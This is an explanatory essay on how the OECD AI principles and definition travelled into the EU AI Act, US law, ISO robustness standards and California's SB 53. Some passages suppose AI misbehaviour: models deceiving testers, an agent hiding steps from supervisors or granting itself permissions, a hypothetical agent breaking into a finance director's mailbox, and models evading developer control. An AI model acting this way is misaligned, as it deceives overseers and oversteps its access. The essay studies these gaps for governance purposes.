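# Whether early, vague AI principles constrain or enable later technical safety standards

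## What AI principles and technical standards are, and how one could shape the other

AI principles are broad statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence, such as fairly, transparently or safely. Between 2016 and 2021, governments, international organisations, companies and professional groups published many lists of them, known here as principle sets. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 such initiatives. Principle sets are not binding, but many later laws, standards and testing requirements use the same headings, and scholars disagree about whether the inherited wording helped their drafters. The disagreement matters most for two features of recent AI, autonomy and deception. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human involvement, and deception is behaviour by an AI model that leads its users,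 developers or testers to false beliefs.

A much-used principle set comes from the OECD, an organisation in which 38 mostly wealthy countries work together on economic policy. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to prepare the ground, and on 22 May 2019 ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It has five "values-based" principles:

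- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet
- human-centred values and fairness: those who build or run AI should respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law
- transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with AI, and be able to understand and challenge its results
- robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly for as long as they are in use
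- accountability: those who build or run AI should answer for how it works

In the announcement, published by AIhub as *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019), the OECD's secretary-general predicted that the principles would be "a global reference point for trustworthy AI". The OECD now counts 47 adherents. Their commitment is political. An OECD recommendation has no legal force, and adherents are expected only to do their best to follow it.

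A law turns such an aim into a duty on particular people, usually with penalties. A technical standard is a document agreed in a recognised standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It sets rules, methods or terms for repeated use, so that engineers in different firms can do the same thing in the same way. An evaluation requirement obliges or commits someone to test an AI model or system for stated capabilities or behaviour. These categories overlap in practice. Schiff (2026) points out in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* that a voluntary standard can become mandatory in effect once a law refers to it. The OECD describes its recommendation as the first intergovernmental "standard" on AI, though engineers use the word in a different sense.

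### One principle, from aim to pass mark

Robustness, from the fourth OECD heading, is an aim that needs much more work before it can become a test. In the OECD text, it means roughly that a system should keep functioning appropriately in both normal and adverse conditions, without unreasonable safety risk. Governments could agree to include robustness without settling what "appropriately" or "unreasonable" meant.

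The European Union's legislators had to decide more when they wrote the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. They had to choose which systems the duty would cover, and chose "high-risk" ones, such as systems used in hiring or built into medical devices. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. An explanatory clause, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and to the state of the art. The legislators therefore settled which systems are covered and what the appropriate level depends on, but Article 15 contains no figure or test. Under its second paragraph, the Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. The duty to declare performance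 levels in the instructions for use covers only accuracy. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article starts to apply on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the rest. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses the article to narrow the gap between its legal terms and the vocabulary of machine-learning research, with the drafters of standards and benchmarks in mind.

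Those drafters have to pick a method. ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical technology, have a series on the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. The first part, a 2021 overview that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), sorts the methods into three families. Statistical methods measure performance on test data, formal methods prove a property mathematically, and empirical methods rely on field trials, benchmarks and checks after the fact. The choice affects what a tester may claim. In the second part of the series, ISO (2023) explains that statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps up its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis.

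The third part, on statistical methods, exists as a December 2025 draft by ISO (2025). One of its examples is a speech recogniser for German as people speak it in Germany. A tester first draws the boundary of the system's domain. Here Austrian German falls outside it, though the tester may still want to know how the system copes with it. Next comes a list of perturbations, the disturbances the system ought to withstand: distant voices, a cheap microphone, a corrupted file. Then the tester chooses a metric. One option in the draft is the drop in performance. If A is the system's accuracy on clean recordings and A′ its accuracy with voices in the background, the drop is

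d = A − A′.

If the figures were, for example, 96% and 89%, d would be 7 percentage points. The tester repeats the measurement for each perturbation and for combinations that could plausibly occur together.

Whether 7 points is good enough is still undecided. The system passes if d is no larger than some threshold t, but the draft requires the organisation doing the assessment to define its own thresholds and justify them in its documentation. Schiff finds more widely that standards on robustness and bias often don't set precise numerical thresholds. A decent reason for leaving them out is that 7 points may be tolerable in a dictation app but not on an emergency line. However, this leaves the firm to make the hardest decision, how much failure to accept and who should bear it, after ministers, legislators and a committee have each passed it on.

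The meaning of "robustness" has also narrowed. The draft describes it as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". This definition works well for noise and dialects, but poorly for a model that scores well on every test while misleading the people running the tests, because the scores themselves are then unreliable. The OECD heading could be blamed for this narrowing, but so could the engineers, who already used "robustness" in this sense before 2019.

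### How vague wording could help

According to the enabling hypothesis, the early drafters made later standards easier to write by leaving out the details. The simplest explanation is that governments can agree on vague principles more easily than on specific ones. It is hard to imagine the forty-two governments that signed up to robustness also agreeing on a value of t.

In legal theory, an "incompletely theorized agreement" lets people settle a practical matter while setting aside their dispute about the reasons for it. The usual example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommended such agreements to AI policy researchers, who were then divided between those worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about much more capable systems in the future. The two camps could back the same rule on, say, disinformation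 without agreeing on why it mattered. Stix and Maas expected rules made this way to last longer, because they need not assume any advance in AI or become obsolete when one comes.

This is weaker support for principle sets than it seems. Stix and Maas recommend agreeing on a concrete measure and leaving out the theory, as in their example of a certification scheme with named safety tests. Signatories to a principle set tend instead to agree on abstract words and leave out the measure. Stix and Maas regard this as the worst of both worlds, since vague values give nobody anything definite to do and also make the underlying disagreement harder to discuss. The OECD text is a partial exception. Besides the five principles, its recommendations to governments include promoting global technical standards developed by consensus, which at least commits adherents to a process.

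Principles could also help by providing a shared vocabulary. *From What to How* (2019) compared several sets of principles, including those from the OECD, the EU and Beijing, and found an emerging consensus on what AI should aspire to. The consensus was fragile, because the sets used different terms and had gaps between them, but designing AI together would have been harder without the common framework. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) gave principles a more specific use. It proposed that a company's internal auditors, lacking formal standards, should take the company's declared principles as a "North Star" and organise their risk analysis around the ways a system might fail to meet them. Intergovernmental principles would work the same way, giving testers something to test against even if the testers had to supply most of the content.

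The last mechanism is room for risks that nobody foresaw. General terms can be applied to new cases, and the OECD says it wanted a text "flexible enough to stand the test of time". Its record on this is mixed. The OECD reports that its own 2024 review found the recommendation still fully relevant, including for generative AI, but also called for changes. Adherents had already rewritten the definition of an AI system in 2023, and in 2024 they added, among other things, that people should be able to override or shut down a system that shows undesired behaviour. The addition suggests that the 2019 wording did not clearly cover this. But the changes fit under the original five headings with only some rewording, and a detailed treaty would probably have been harder to reopen.

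### How it could get in the way

The rival hypothesis is that early wording fixed assumptions that later drafters could not easily drop. It rests on path dependence, the tendency of an early choice to persist because later choices build on it and make it harder to change. Stix and Maas also warned of this in 2021, describing AI policy as still flexible but likely to grow rigid as framings, public perceptions and the parties' interests hardened.

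Principles can shape standards most directly through copied definitions. If a legislature copies its definition of an AI system from a set of principles, every duty in the law applies only to systems that fit that definition, and so does every standard written to support the law. A drafter who later changes the wording loses compatibility with everyone else who copied the original. The OECD's 2019 definition, which included the phrase "human-defined objectives", is the obvious case to examine.

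Principles could also shape standards through the way committees divide their work. Suppose officials commission separate standards for robustness, transparency and human oversight because each is a separate principle. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools with little human input. If an agent hid some of those steps from its supervisors, that would be a problem of transparency and oversight, and arguably of robustness too. Each working group could reasonably assume that another was dealing with it. ISO's quality model for AI systems already classes robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability. That is sensible for a speech recogniser, but one would not naturally look there for a test of concealment.

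The third mechanism is the impression that somebody has already covered a risk. Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, calls a broader version of this the "governance illusion". He argues that the public sees summits and declarations and reasonably infers that someone is in charge. Campaigners and experts, in his account, know better, but they spend their limited time on advisory panels, and when they ask for binding rules they hear that governance is already under way. The same thing could happen inside a standards committee, where a document titled "robustness" might make a further proposal look redundant.

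Floridi's examples of harm are less convincing than the mechanism. He cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients by averaging their incomes, and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court struck down in 2020. He notes that both countries had formally adopted AI ethics principles. But both systems were in place before the OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, so they show that adopting principles did not quickly undo an existing system, not that principles made anyone complacent about building one.

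The strength of the lock-in is uncertain. Auld, Casovan and colleagues studied how private actors and states interact over ethical standards for AI. They distinguished three pathways, in which companies and civil society groups may use private schemes to fend states off, to push them, or to inspire them. They judged that AI ethics was mostly on the second, which the Responsible AI Institute summarises as private actors pressing states to institutionalise particular rules. Auld and colleagues thought this could favour whichever standards came first, but they also expected shifting demands, attention-grabbing events and local adaptation to keep producing new schemes, which would weaken any early advantage.

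A heading can also survive for years because people still find it useful, so its survival alone doesn't show path dependence. Showing lock-in requires evidence that someone wanted to change the wording but found it too difficult. The OECD amended its own text twice within five years of adopting it, so that text was not locked in, though the laws and standards that copied from it may be.

### Whether principles do much at all

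Both hypotheses assume that the wording had some effect. Mittelstadt gives reasons to doubt this. He compares AI with medicine, where a short list of ethical principles has had real influence, and argues that medicine has four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty of loyalty. They have a long professional history, with norms that the profession has revised after its own disasters. They have tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees. Finally, they can lose their licences. Software developers mostly owe their loyalty to a company and its shareholders, and they don't need a licence to work.

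Mittelstadt's other argument bears more directly on standards. Words like "fairness" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts: people can reasonably disagree about what they mean, and the disagreement only surfaces when someone tries to apply them. Each step from principle to norm to technical requirement therefore involves a new value judgement that needs its own justification. In the case of the German speech recogniser, the agreement of 42 governments on robustness does not support choosing 7 points over 5 or 10. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis which found that professional codes had a discernible effect on unethical behaviour only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. He thinks principles without enforcement risk giving "false assurances".

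The comparison with medicine is probably weaker evidence about standards than about individual conscience. A manufacturer with no professional ethos may still follow a technical standard if the law refers to it and market access depends on it. Mittelstadt allows for this, writing that the principled approach could be called a success if a unified regulatory framework with clear duties towards users emerged from AI ethics. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes part of the way towards such a framework, but it does not require developers to put users' interests before their own.

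Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, treats the poor record as something better drafting could improve. She agreed that policy changes directly traceable to a principle set were rare, while allowing that most sets were then under two years old. Her exception was the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, whose seven requirements became the basis for the legal duties that the Commission proposed for high-risk systems. From the way an expert group wrote those guidelines she drew three proposals:

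- Survey the technical, social and legal landscape before drafting. "An AI should not unduly influence human agency" is too broad to act on, for example, until someone has established what synthetic audio and video can do and which laws already apply to them.
- Bring in people from many sectors, and take outside feedback both during the drafting and after publication.
- Publish the principles together with tools for carrying them out.

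These proposals are sensible, but the evidence for them is a single case, chosen because it succeeded. Stix also coordinated the expert group, so she knew its work closely but may have judged it generously. A more serious problem is that the Commission had appointed the group and also had the power to propose legislation, so worse-drafted guidelines in the same position might have done as well.

Floridi, a member of the same group, puts more weight on the institution. He mainly complains that there are now too many principles. He compares declarations to money: when a central bank issues more money and output does not grow, each unit buys less, and when governments issue more declarations without adding any means of enforcement, each one changes behaviour less. He directs this criticism at what he calls substitutive soft law, non-binding texts that take the place of binding ones, and exempts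 iterative soft law, which leads towards binding texts. Four signs of the iterative kind are a review or expiry clause, an explicit role in preparing for a binding instrument with a timeline, duties assigned to identifiable actors, and some monitoring. By these signs, he classes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the declarations of the AI summits from Bletchley in 2023 to New Delhi in 2026 as mainly substitutive. He considers the OECD principles a partial exception because of the OECD's existing system of peer review and the EU's ability to legislate.

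The three papers agree more than their titles suggest. Mittelstadt holds that principles alone are not enough, and Stix and Floridi both think that some principles become effective once an institution with real powers adopts them. None of them closely examines whether the inherited wording then made later drafting easier or excluded something. Answering that question requires comparing texts.

### Four questions for every case

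The comparison comes down to the same four questions each time.

1. What did the early text say? The version matters. Anyone who opens the OECD recommendation today finds the amendments of 2023 and 2024 merged into it, and could easily credit the 2019 drafters with the passage on overriding and shutting down systems.

2. Is there evidence that its wording travelled, by citation or copying and not mere resemblance? Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco (2024), in *AI Robustness, Security and Safety*, compared rules in China, the EU, the United States and elsewhere with the OECD's fourth principle. They found a patchwork of requirements, with differences in detail even where governments had imposed the same kind of requirement. They describe the patchwork as implementing the principle, but similar subject matter cannot establish that. China is not an OECD member, and although leaders of the G20 countries,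 China among them, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text in June 2019, Chinese officials had reasons of their own to want safe systems. A citation, a copied phrase or a statement by the drafters is much better evidence.

3. What does the later standard or test require? Schiff distinguishes process standards, which prescribe steps such as carrying out an impact assessment, from outcome standards, which set a level of performance to reach. A firm can follow every step of a process standard and still end up with a bad system. An outcome standard is harder to satisfy on paper, but firms may game it, and auditors may struggle to check it.

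4. Are autonomy and deception covered, and if not, is the wording the reason? This is the hardest to answer, because a gap can have several causes. Nobody may know how to run the test. The law may attach its duties to a product's intended purpose, which says little about a model with a thousand uses. Or the people who understood the risk may not have been in the room: an early report on AI standards from FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, noted that leading AI research organisations with wider safety concerns were conspicuously absent from the standards bodies. The wording is to blame only if drafters who wanted to cover the risk had to leave it out, or work around the inherited text to get it in. If a committee could have written a test for deception under "transparency" or "robustness" and did not, the words left it room, and the explanation has to come from somewhere else.

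## The OECD definition of an AI system

The OECD's 2019 recommendation defines an AI system and sets out five principles. The definition is easier to trace into later laws than the principles are, because legislators copied whole phrases from it. Any kind of system that the definition left out would also fall outside those laws.

In 2019 the OECD described an AI system as a machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". That phrase is the part of the definition most likely to have excluded some systems. By 2023 chatbots were in wide use, and it was no longer obvious that a person had defined all their objectives. The OECD's Council replaced the definition on 8 November 2023, six months before it revised other parts of the recommendation.

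### What changed in November 2023

Almost every phrase changed, and the OECD published its reasons one by one.

| Element | 2019 | November 2023 | The OECD's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers program some objectives directly, but systems can also learn them |
| Inference | absent | the system "infers, from the input it receives", how to produce outputs | To bring out the part that data and rules play |
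| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | the same three, plus "content" | To make clear that generative AI counts |
| Environment | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | Virtual environments are real too |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | Readers might have thought that one system's autonomy changes over time |
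| Adaptiveness | absent | systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems go on changing in use |

By the OECD's own account, the old definition already covered generative AI, because text, video and images are technically a subset of the outputs it listed. Adding "content" to the list means regulators don't have to argue the point.

Adaptiveness is a more substantial addition. The OECD followed the new definition with an explanatory memorandum in 2024. *What is AI?*, a summary by OECD staff, points out that if a system adapts after release, the assurances its developer gave at release may no longer hold. The developer would need assurances for every future version of the system, whatever data it receives. The summary suggests building automated tests into the process of adaptation, so that a system that started out fair does not become biased. If the German speech recogniser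 had spent a year adjusting itself to its users' voices, a 7-point drop measured at release would be weak evidence of how it performed by then.

The OECD changed the definition before the rest of the text for two reasons. The 2019 recommendation had instructed an OECD committee to report on it within five years, so a review was already under way. Member countries then decided to treat the definition as urgent, partly for technical accuracy and partly because the EU and Japan were working on their own rules and the OECD wanted everyone to use the same definition.

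### Whose objectives?

In the memorandum the OECD sorts objectives into four kinds, which can overlap in a single system:

- explicit and human-defined: the developer writes the objective into the system, as with a simple classifier or a game-playing program
- implicit in rules: a driving system has a rule to stop at red lights, but the aim behind the rule, avoiding accidents, appears nowhere in the system
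- implicit in training data: a large language model learns to imitate human writing, and its engineers may not know what objectives the writing contains
- not fully known in advance: a recommender system gradually works out what a particular user wants

"Human-defined" fits the first kind exactly. It fits the second and fourth reasonably well, since someone wrote the traffic rule with accidents in mind and the user supplies the preferences, though slowly. It fits the third kind less well, because it is odd to say that a human defined a model's objectives if engineers don't know which ones it has learned. This third kind can include what researchers call misalignment, a mismatch between the objectives people intend and those a system actually pursues. It can also include deception, because a model might learn from its training to tell testers what they want to hear. However, including such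 a system in the definition does not require anyone to look for the problem.

The OECD still holds that the setting of objectives "can always be traced back to a human", namely whoever began the development process. It adds that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives, and sometimes set objectives for other systems. The two statements are compatible only if "traced back" means something fairly weak. Any sub-objective can be traced to a person because somebody decided to train the model, but that person need not have chosen it, foreseen it or known about it. This might satisfy a court looking for someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't help a tester find out what the system is pursuing. The OECD says that its definition deliberately leaves questions of liability to each jurisdiction.

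A similar assumption remains in the memorandum's account of autonomy, which presupposes that humans have first delegated it to the system. This account fits an agent whose owner tells it to work unsupervised, but it fits less well when an agent gives itself permissions its owner never granted. The problem matters less because the assumption is in the memorandum, not in the definition that legislators copied.

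Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, sharply criticizes the revision in *Lineage Entries*, a collection of commentaries by Custis, Walker and colleagues that Aspen Digital published in 2026. She doubts that anyone can tell what an "implicit objective" is. In machine learning, an objective function is a mathematical expression, usually written out in full by a developer, and it differs from what a person broadly wants. An implicit objective might be a step that the system works out for itself, such as fetching the bread when someone asks for a sandwich, but the person has still given an explicit instruction. Mitchell also objects that the new text removes human developers from the definition, as if AI systems existed apart from the people who make them.

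Nathan Walker, who wrote about American law for the same collection, proposes "direct or indirect human-defined objectives". This would restore the mention of humans to the definition, and it would cover the sandwich. It is less clear that it covers an objective a model learned without anyone's knowledge. It would if "indirect" included anything that results from a training process humans set up, but then the phrase would mean much the same as the OECD's "traced back".

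### From a textbook into law

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) studied the definition's origins and later use. They searched three databases for papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 papers and kept 37. Separately, they manually reviewed more than 80 regulations, standards and policy documents, focusing on the EU, the United States and China. They traced most of the official definitions to the OECD, and from there to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

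The textbook's central idea is the agent, which perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. An "agent function" maps whatever the agent has perceived so far to an action. The expert group that the OECD convened in 2018 described an AI system in nearly the same way. In its version, which appears in the OECD's *How artificial intelligence works*, sensors collect data, an "operational logic" turns the data into recommendations, predictions or decisions for a given set of objectives, and actuators change the environment accordingly. The group acknowledged its debt to Russell and Norvig, and its paper gives "intelligent agent" as another name for an AI system. The OECD confirms that the paper informed the 2019 recommendation, so the drafters had thought of agents, even if the definition later seemed a poor fit for AI agents.

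The evidence that definitions written after 2019 borrowed from the OECD's varies in strength. It is strongest for the 2023 risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, which states that it adapted its definition from the OECD's recommendation and from ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology. The evidence is nearly as strong for the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which the US Congress passed in 2020. Its definition (U.S. Code, 2024) uses the phrases "human-defined objectives" and "real or virtual environments" in the same order as the OECD's. It then says that AI systems perceive environments, abstract their perceptions into models and use the models to formulate options, which are the three steps in the expert group's paper. The Act's drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at that sequence independently.

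The evidence that ISO/IEC 22989 itself drew on the OECD definition is weaker. The 2022 standard refers to the expert group's paper in an annex on the life cycle of AI systems. But it defines an AI system as an "engineered system", where the OECD has "machine-based", and its definition of a model comes from older ISO standards. The documented borrowing is therefore limited to the life cycle. Sun and colleagues also had to rely on previews and excerpts of some ISO texts, because ISO charges for them.

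The evidence that the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, drew on the OECD definition comes from the OECD itself. Sheehan (2025), in *Jerry Sheehan's speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit*, listed the Council's convention on AI among the texts that the definition had informed, along with the US Act and the EU's AI Act. Sheehan directs the OECD's work on science and technology, so he was well placed to know but had some reason to overstate the definition's influence. In other cases the only evidence is similar wording. A Brazilian bill of 2023, which appears in the IAPP's *International Definitions of Artificial Intelligence*, a table compiled by an association of privacy professionals, describes a computer system that infers how to achieve "a given set of objectives". The quoted phrase resembles the OECD's first definition and the verb "infers" resembles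 its second, but without a citation or a statement from the drafters, this is weak evidence that they borrowed from the OECD.

The EU's AI Act borrowed from both versions. According to Sun and colleagues, the European Commission's 2021 proposal adapted the OECD's earlier work, and recitals and supporting documents acknowledge the influence. The final Act of 2024 takes "explicit or implicit objectives" and its references to inference and content from the November 2023 text. It also uses the 2019 phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had just dropped because it could be misread. Custis and colleagues list the Act among the users of the 2019 definition, but it also draws on the 2023 one.

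The EU had borrowed from the OECD's definition, but the OECD also revised that definition in 2023 partly to stay aligned with the EU. The OECD wrote in the memorandum that it had shaped the new definition to support alignment with processes in the EU, and it wrote elsewhere that this would reinforce its own "foundational position". When the change came out, CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the EU was expected to adopt the new wording. The revision complicates the idea of path dependence. The need for compatible wording is supposed to keep that wording fixed, but in 2023 the need helped to change it, because the EU was still drafting. The same need would probably discourage changes now, since the OECD could not depart far from its 2023 wording without breaking the alignment it had sought.

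The clearest example of old wording persisting is the US federal statute, which still says "human-defined objectives". Walker reports that Presidents Biden and Trump used its definition in a total of six executive orders from 2023 to 2025, and argues that Congress should replace it. This is weak evidence of path dependence, because Walker describes no failed attempt to amend the definition. The statute also mainly coordinates the work of federal agencies, so its wording has probably done little harm so far. Walker notes that a 2022 law and a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office rely on a still older definition from a defence statute. That looks like ordinary legislative inertia, which would have affected any definition.

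### Where a model ends and a system begins

The 2019 recommendation defines an AI system, but the OECD's supporting papers also describe AI models. Today, "AI model" commonly means the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, and "AI system" means the model together with the interface, tools and other parts that make it usable. Sun and colleagues found that successive OECD papers made this distinction less clear.

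In the expert group's 2019 paper, a model was a representation of the system's environment, and a separate operational logic determined what the system did. In its 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, the OECD put the label "AI model" where the operational logic had been on the diagram, but the text still described the model as a representation. The OECD's stated aim was to simplify. In its 2024 memorandum, it had to deal with systems that have no representation of their environment. In model-free reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trial and error which action to take, without predicting what each action would lead to. The OECD widened "model" to include the learned rule for choosing actions, so the word could then mean either that rule or a representation of the environment. Sun and colleagues count five different accounts of a model in the memorandum.

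It would be unfair to blame the OECD for all of this. Engineers call a large language model a "model" although it is hard to say what it is a model of, especially after its developers have trained it further to behave as an assistant. Sun and colleagues observe that the meanings of both terms changed with the technology. The OECD acknowledged that people interpret the word "model" differently, which is acceptable in a non-binding text.

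An unclear distinction between models and systems causes more difficulty in a law that attaches different duties to each. The AI Act has one set of duties for providers of high-risk AI systems and another for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. Under one of its recitals, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. But Sun and colleagues find that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines clearly define "AI model".

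Suppose one company trains a language model and a second company builds a legal assistant on it. The second company writes standing instructions, connects a database of judgments, and trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes how the model responds. The second company has plainly made a system, but whether it has also made a new model, and taken on a model provider's duties, depends on where the boundary between model and system is drawn. If that boundary is unclear, both companies may do the same safety work, or each may leave it to the other.

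Sun and colleagues propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture, and that everything else belongs to the system. By this test, the adapter changes the model, but the instructions and the database do not. They are less clear about safety filters, which screen what goes into a model or comes out of it. In one part of their analysis, they say a filter can belong to the model if it has its own trained parameters, but in another they treat output filters as components of the system. They also leave open whether an agent's tools are part of the system, which is a large gap for anyone worried about what the agent might do with them.

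Sun and colleagues support their case with three disputes, the most relevant of which concerns AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted its two developers of producing obscene material for profit. They had argued that the explicit content came from the language model they had integrated, which another company had made. The court looked instead at what they had done themselves, including changing the standing instructions and weakening the safety constraints. The distinction between model and system mattered here, but the court drew it without a better definition, and Sun and colleagues accept that theirs would have led to the same conclusion. The other two disputes, over ChatGPT in Italy and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, were largely about privacy law. So far there is little evidence that the blurred boundary between model and system has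 undermined an enforcement case, but it is reasonable to worry about future cases, in which different companies supply the model, the tools and the finished agent.

### A system under the name of a model

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, defines an AI model mostly in the OECD's terms for an AI system. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that varies in autonomy, pursues "explicit or implicit objectives", and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), gives the same definition. The only term that differs from the OECD's is "engineered", which is ISO's word.

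The drafters probably reused existing wording and changed the term it defined. Section 22757.1 of the California Business and Professions Code uses the same words to define "artificial intelligence", and so does an earlier bill on advanced AI that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed.

The mislabelling may not do much harm, because SB 53's main duties concern "frontier models", which the law identifies mostly by their breadth and by the use of more than 10²⁶ operations in their training. But the law is not consistent about what a model is. It refers to combining a model with "other software", as if the model were one component of a system. Yet its list of catastrophic risks includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or that evades its developer's control. A file of trained parameters can do neither until somebody connects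 it to tools, and as Sun and colleagues argue, the capacity to act belongs to the system. For these risks, the OECD's broad description of a system may serve California better than a strict definition of a model would.

The wording is also likely to last. The law requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but does not require this for "artificial intelligence model", the term on which all three depend.

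### Three systems under both definitions

The OECD gives a bank's credit-scoring program as an example of an AI system. The program combines data about the borrower with rules that people supply, and recommends a score that the bank uses to approve or refuse a loan. The 2019 definition easily covers it. Sun and colleagues point out that the expert group's paper requires an actuator, which the scoring program lacks. However, the OECD allowed a person to fill that role, such as the employee who approves the loan.

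The 2023 definition also covers the scorer if it learned its scoring from past loans. If the bank's staff wrote the scoring rules by hand, whether it is covered depends on the meaning of "infers". The OECD counts rules as a form of input, and computing an output from them as inference. Mitchell disagrees, arguing that rule-based programs do not infer in either the technical or the everyday sense, while conventional weather forecasting, which few people call AI, would fall within the definition. Her reading may be too strict, but the revision introduced doubt about the simplest of the three cases.

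A chatbot meets both definitions. Its developers trained it to predict the next word and then to produce answers that people rate highly, and its user adds an objective by asking for something. Walker worries that someone could misread the American statute as excluding generative AI because it lacks the word "generate", though he thinks one can argue that the statute applies. The OECD's view that content was always a subset of the listed outputs supports that argument.

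Suppose a manager tells an agent to reduce a company's travel costs. The agent sets itself sub-goals: collect last year's invoices, compare airlines, and find out who approves exceptions. To meet the last of these, it decides to get into the finance director's mailbox. The manager defined the objective of cutting costs, but not the objective of getting into the mailbox. Custis and colleagues think such cases are a problem for the 2019 wording, because agents' objectives may not always come from humans.

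The 2019 definition, however, requires only that the system *can* make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that a human has set. The travel agent can do this, so it meets the definition even though it also pursues a goal of its own. Only a system with no human-defined objective would fall outside, and such a system would be hard to find if the OECD is right that objectives always lead back to a human in some sense. The 2023 wording reaches the same result more directly, since it includes implicit objectives and the goal about the mailbox is at most an implicit one. The OECD has since applied the revised definition to agents without replacing it. Its February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, maps the features that people ascribe to AI agents onto the elements of the definition.

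So the old wording excluded very little, and perhaps nothing that anybody has built. Its weakness was that "human-defined objectives" encourages readers to think that anyone who knows a system's instructions knows what it is pursuing. A committee that thought this way would test whether the agent reduced the travel costs and might not ask what else it did in the process. The phrase could plausibly lead to a gap in a standard this way, but that remains a conjecture until someone finds a committee that reasoned like this.

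The new wording also has a gap, because the OECD explains adaptiveness mainly in terms of systems whose models keep changing after release. An agent can change a great deal while its model stays the same, by keeping notes on what worked last time. Those notes are part of the system under the boundary that Sun and colleagues propose, so a developer who tested only the model would miss their effect. But the definition attributes adaptiveness to systems, not just to models, so a standard could still test the whole agent over time.

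An AI system can also fall within a definition and still not be subject to suitable rules. *Mind the Gap* (2026) surveys eleven regulatory and policy frameworks, including the OECD recommendation, and argues that their failure to deal with agentic AI is structural. If so, the fault is more likely to lie in the duties than in the definition, which covers agents. SB 53 supports this view, because its drafters applied the OECD's wording to the wrong term and were still able to write a rule on models that deceive their developers.

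## The OECD safety principle, the NIST framework and the ISO standards

Once a system counts as AI under the OECD's definition, the fourth OECD principle describes how safe it should be. The OECD (2024) reprinted the 2019 wording in a report to its Council, the body through which member countries take decisions. It has three parts:

- AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives. They should "function appropriately", without unreasonable danger to anyone, in "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions".
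- Those who build or run a system should keep its data, processes and decisions traceable, so that people can analyse its results and get answers about them.
- They should manage risk systematically and continuously in every phase of the system's life, including risks to privacy, security and safety and the risk of bias.

Much of this would suit a car or a medical scanner, but it suits an AI agent less well because the wording suggests that people can foresee a system's uses, that a system is unsafe only when it malfunctions, and that somebody can estimate the risk. The text does not strictly include any of these assumptions, and a standards drafter who disagreed with them could read it more broadly.

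### The assumptions behind the 2019 clause

"Foreseeable misuse" is a familiar phrase in product safety. Guide 51, which ISO and the IEC publish for people who write safety standards, defines it as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. A ladder manufacturer, for example, has to expect that someone will stand on the top step. The OECD's experts probably had a similar idea in mind, though the similar wording doesn't prove that they took the phrase from product safety.

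This approach works when a manufacturer can list the likely uses and mistakes. The developer of a language model can't do that, because the model has too many uses. Adding "other adverse conditions" gives a tester little help, because the phrase doesn't specify which conditions to test.

A less obvious problem is that "use" and "misuse" both describe what people do. When the agent in the earlier example got into the finance director's mailbox to cut travel costs, the manager was using it normally and nobody was misusing it. The OECD clause arguably still covers the incident, since a system in normal use did not function appropriately. But a tester who prepared by listing what users might do wrong would have missed it.

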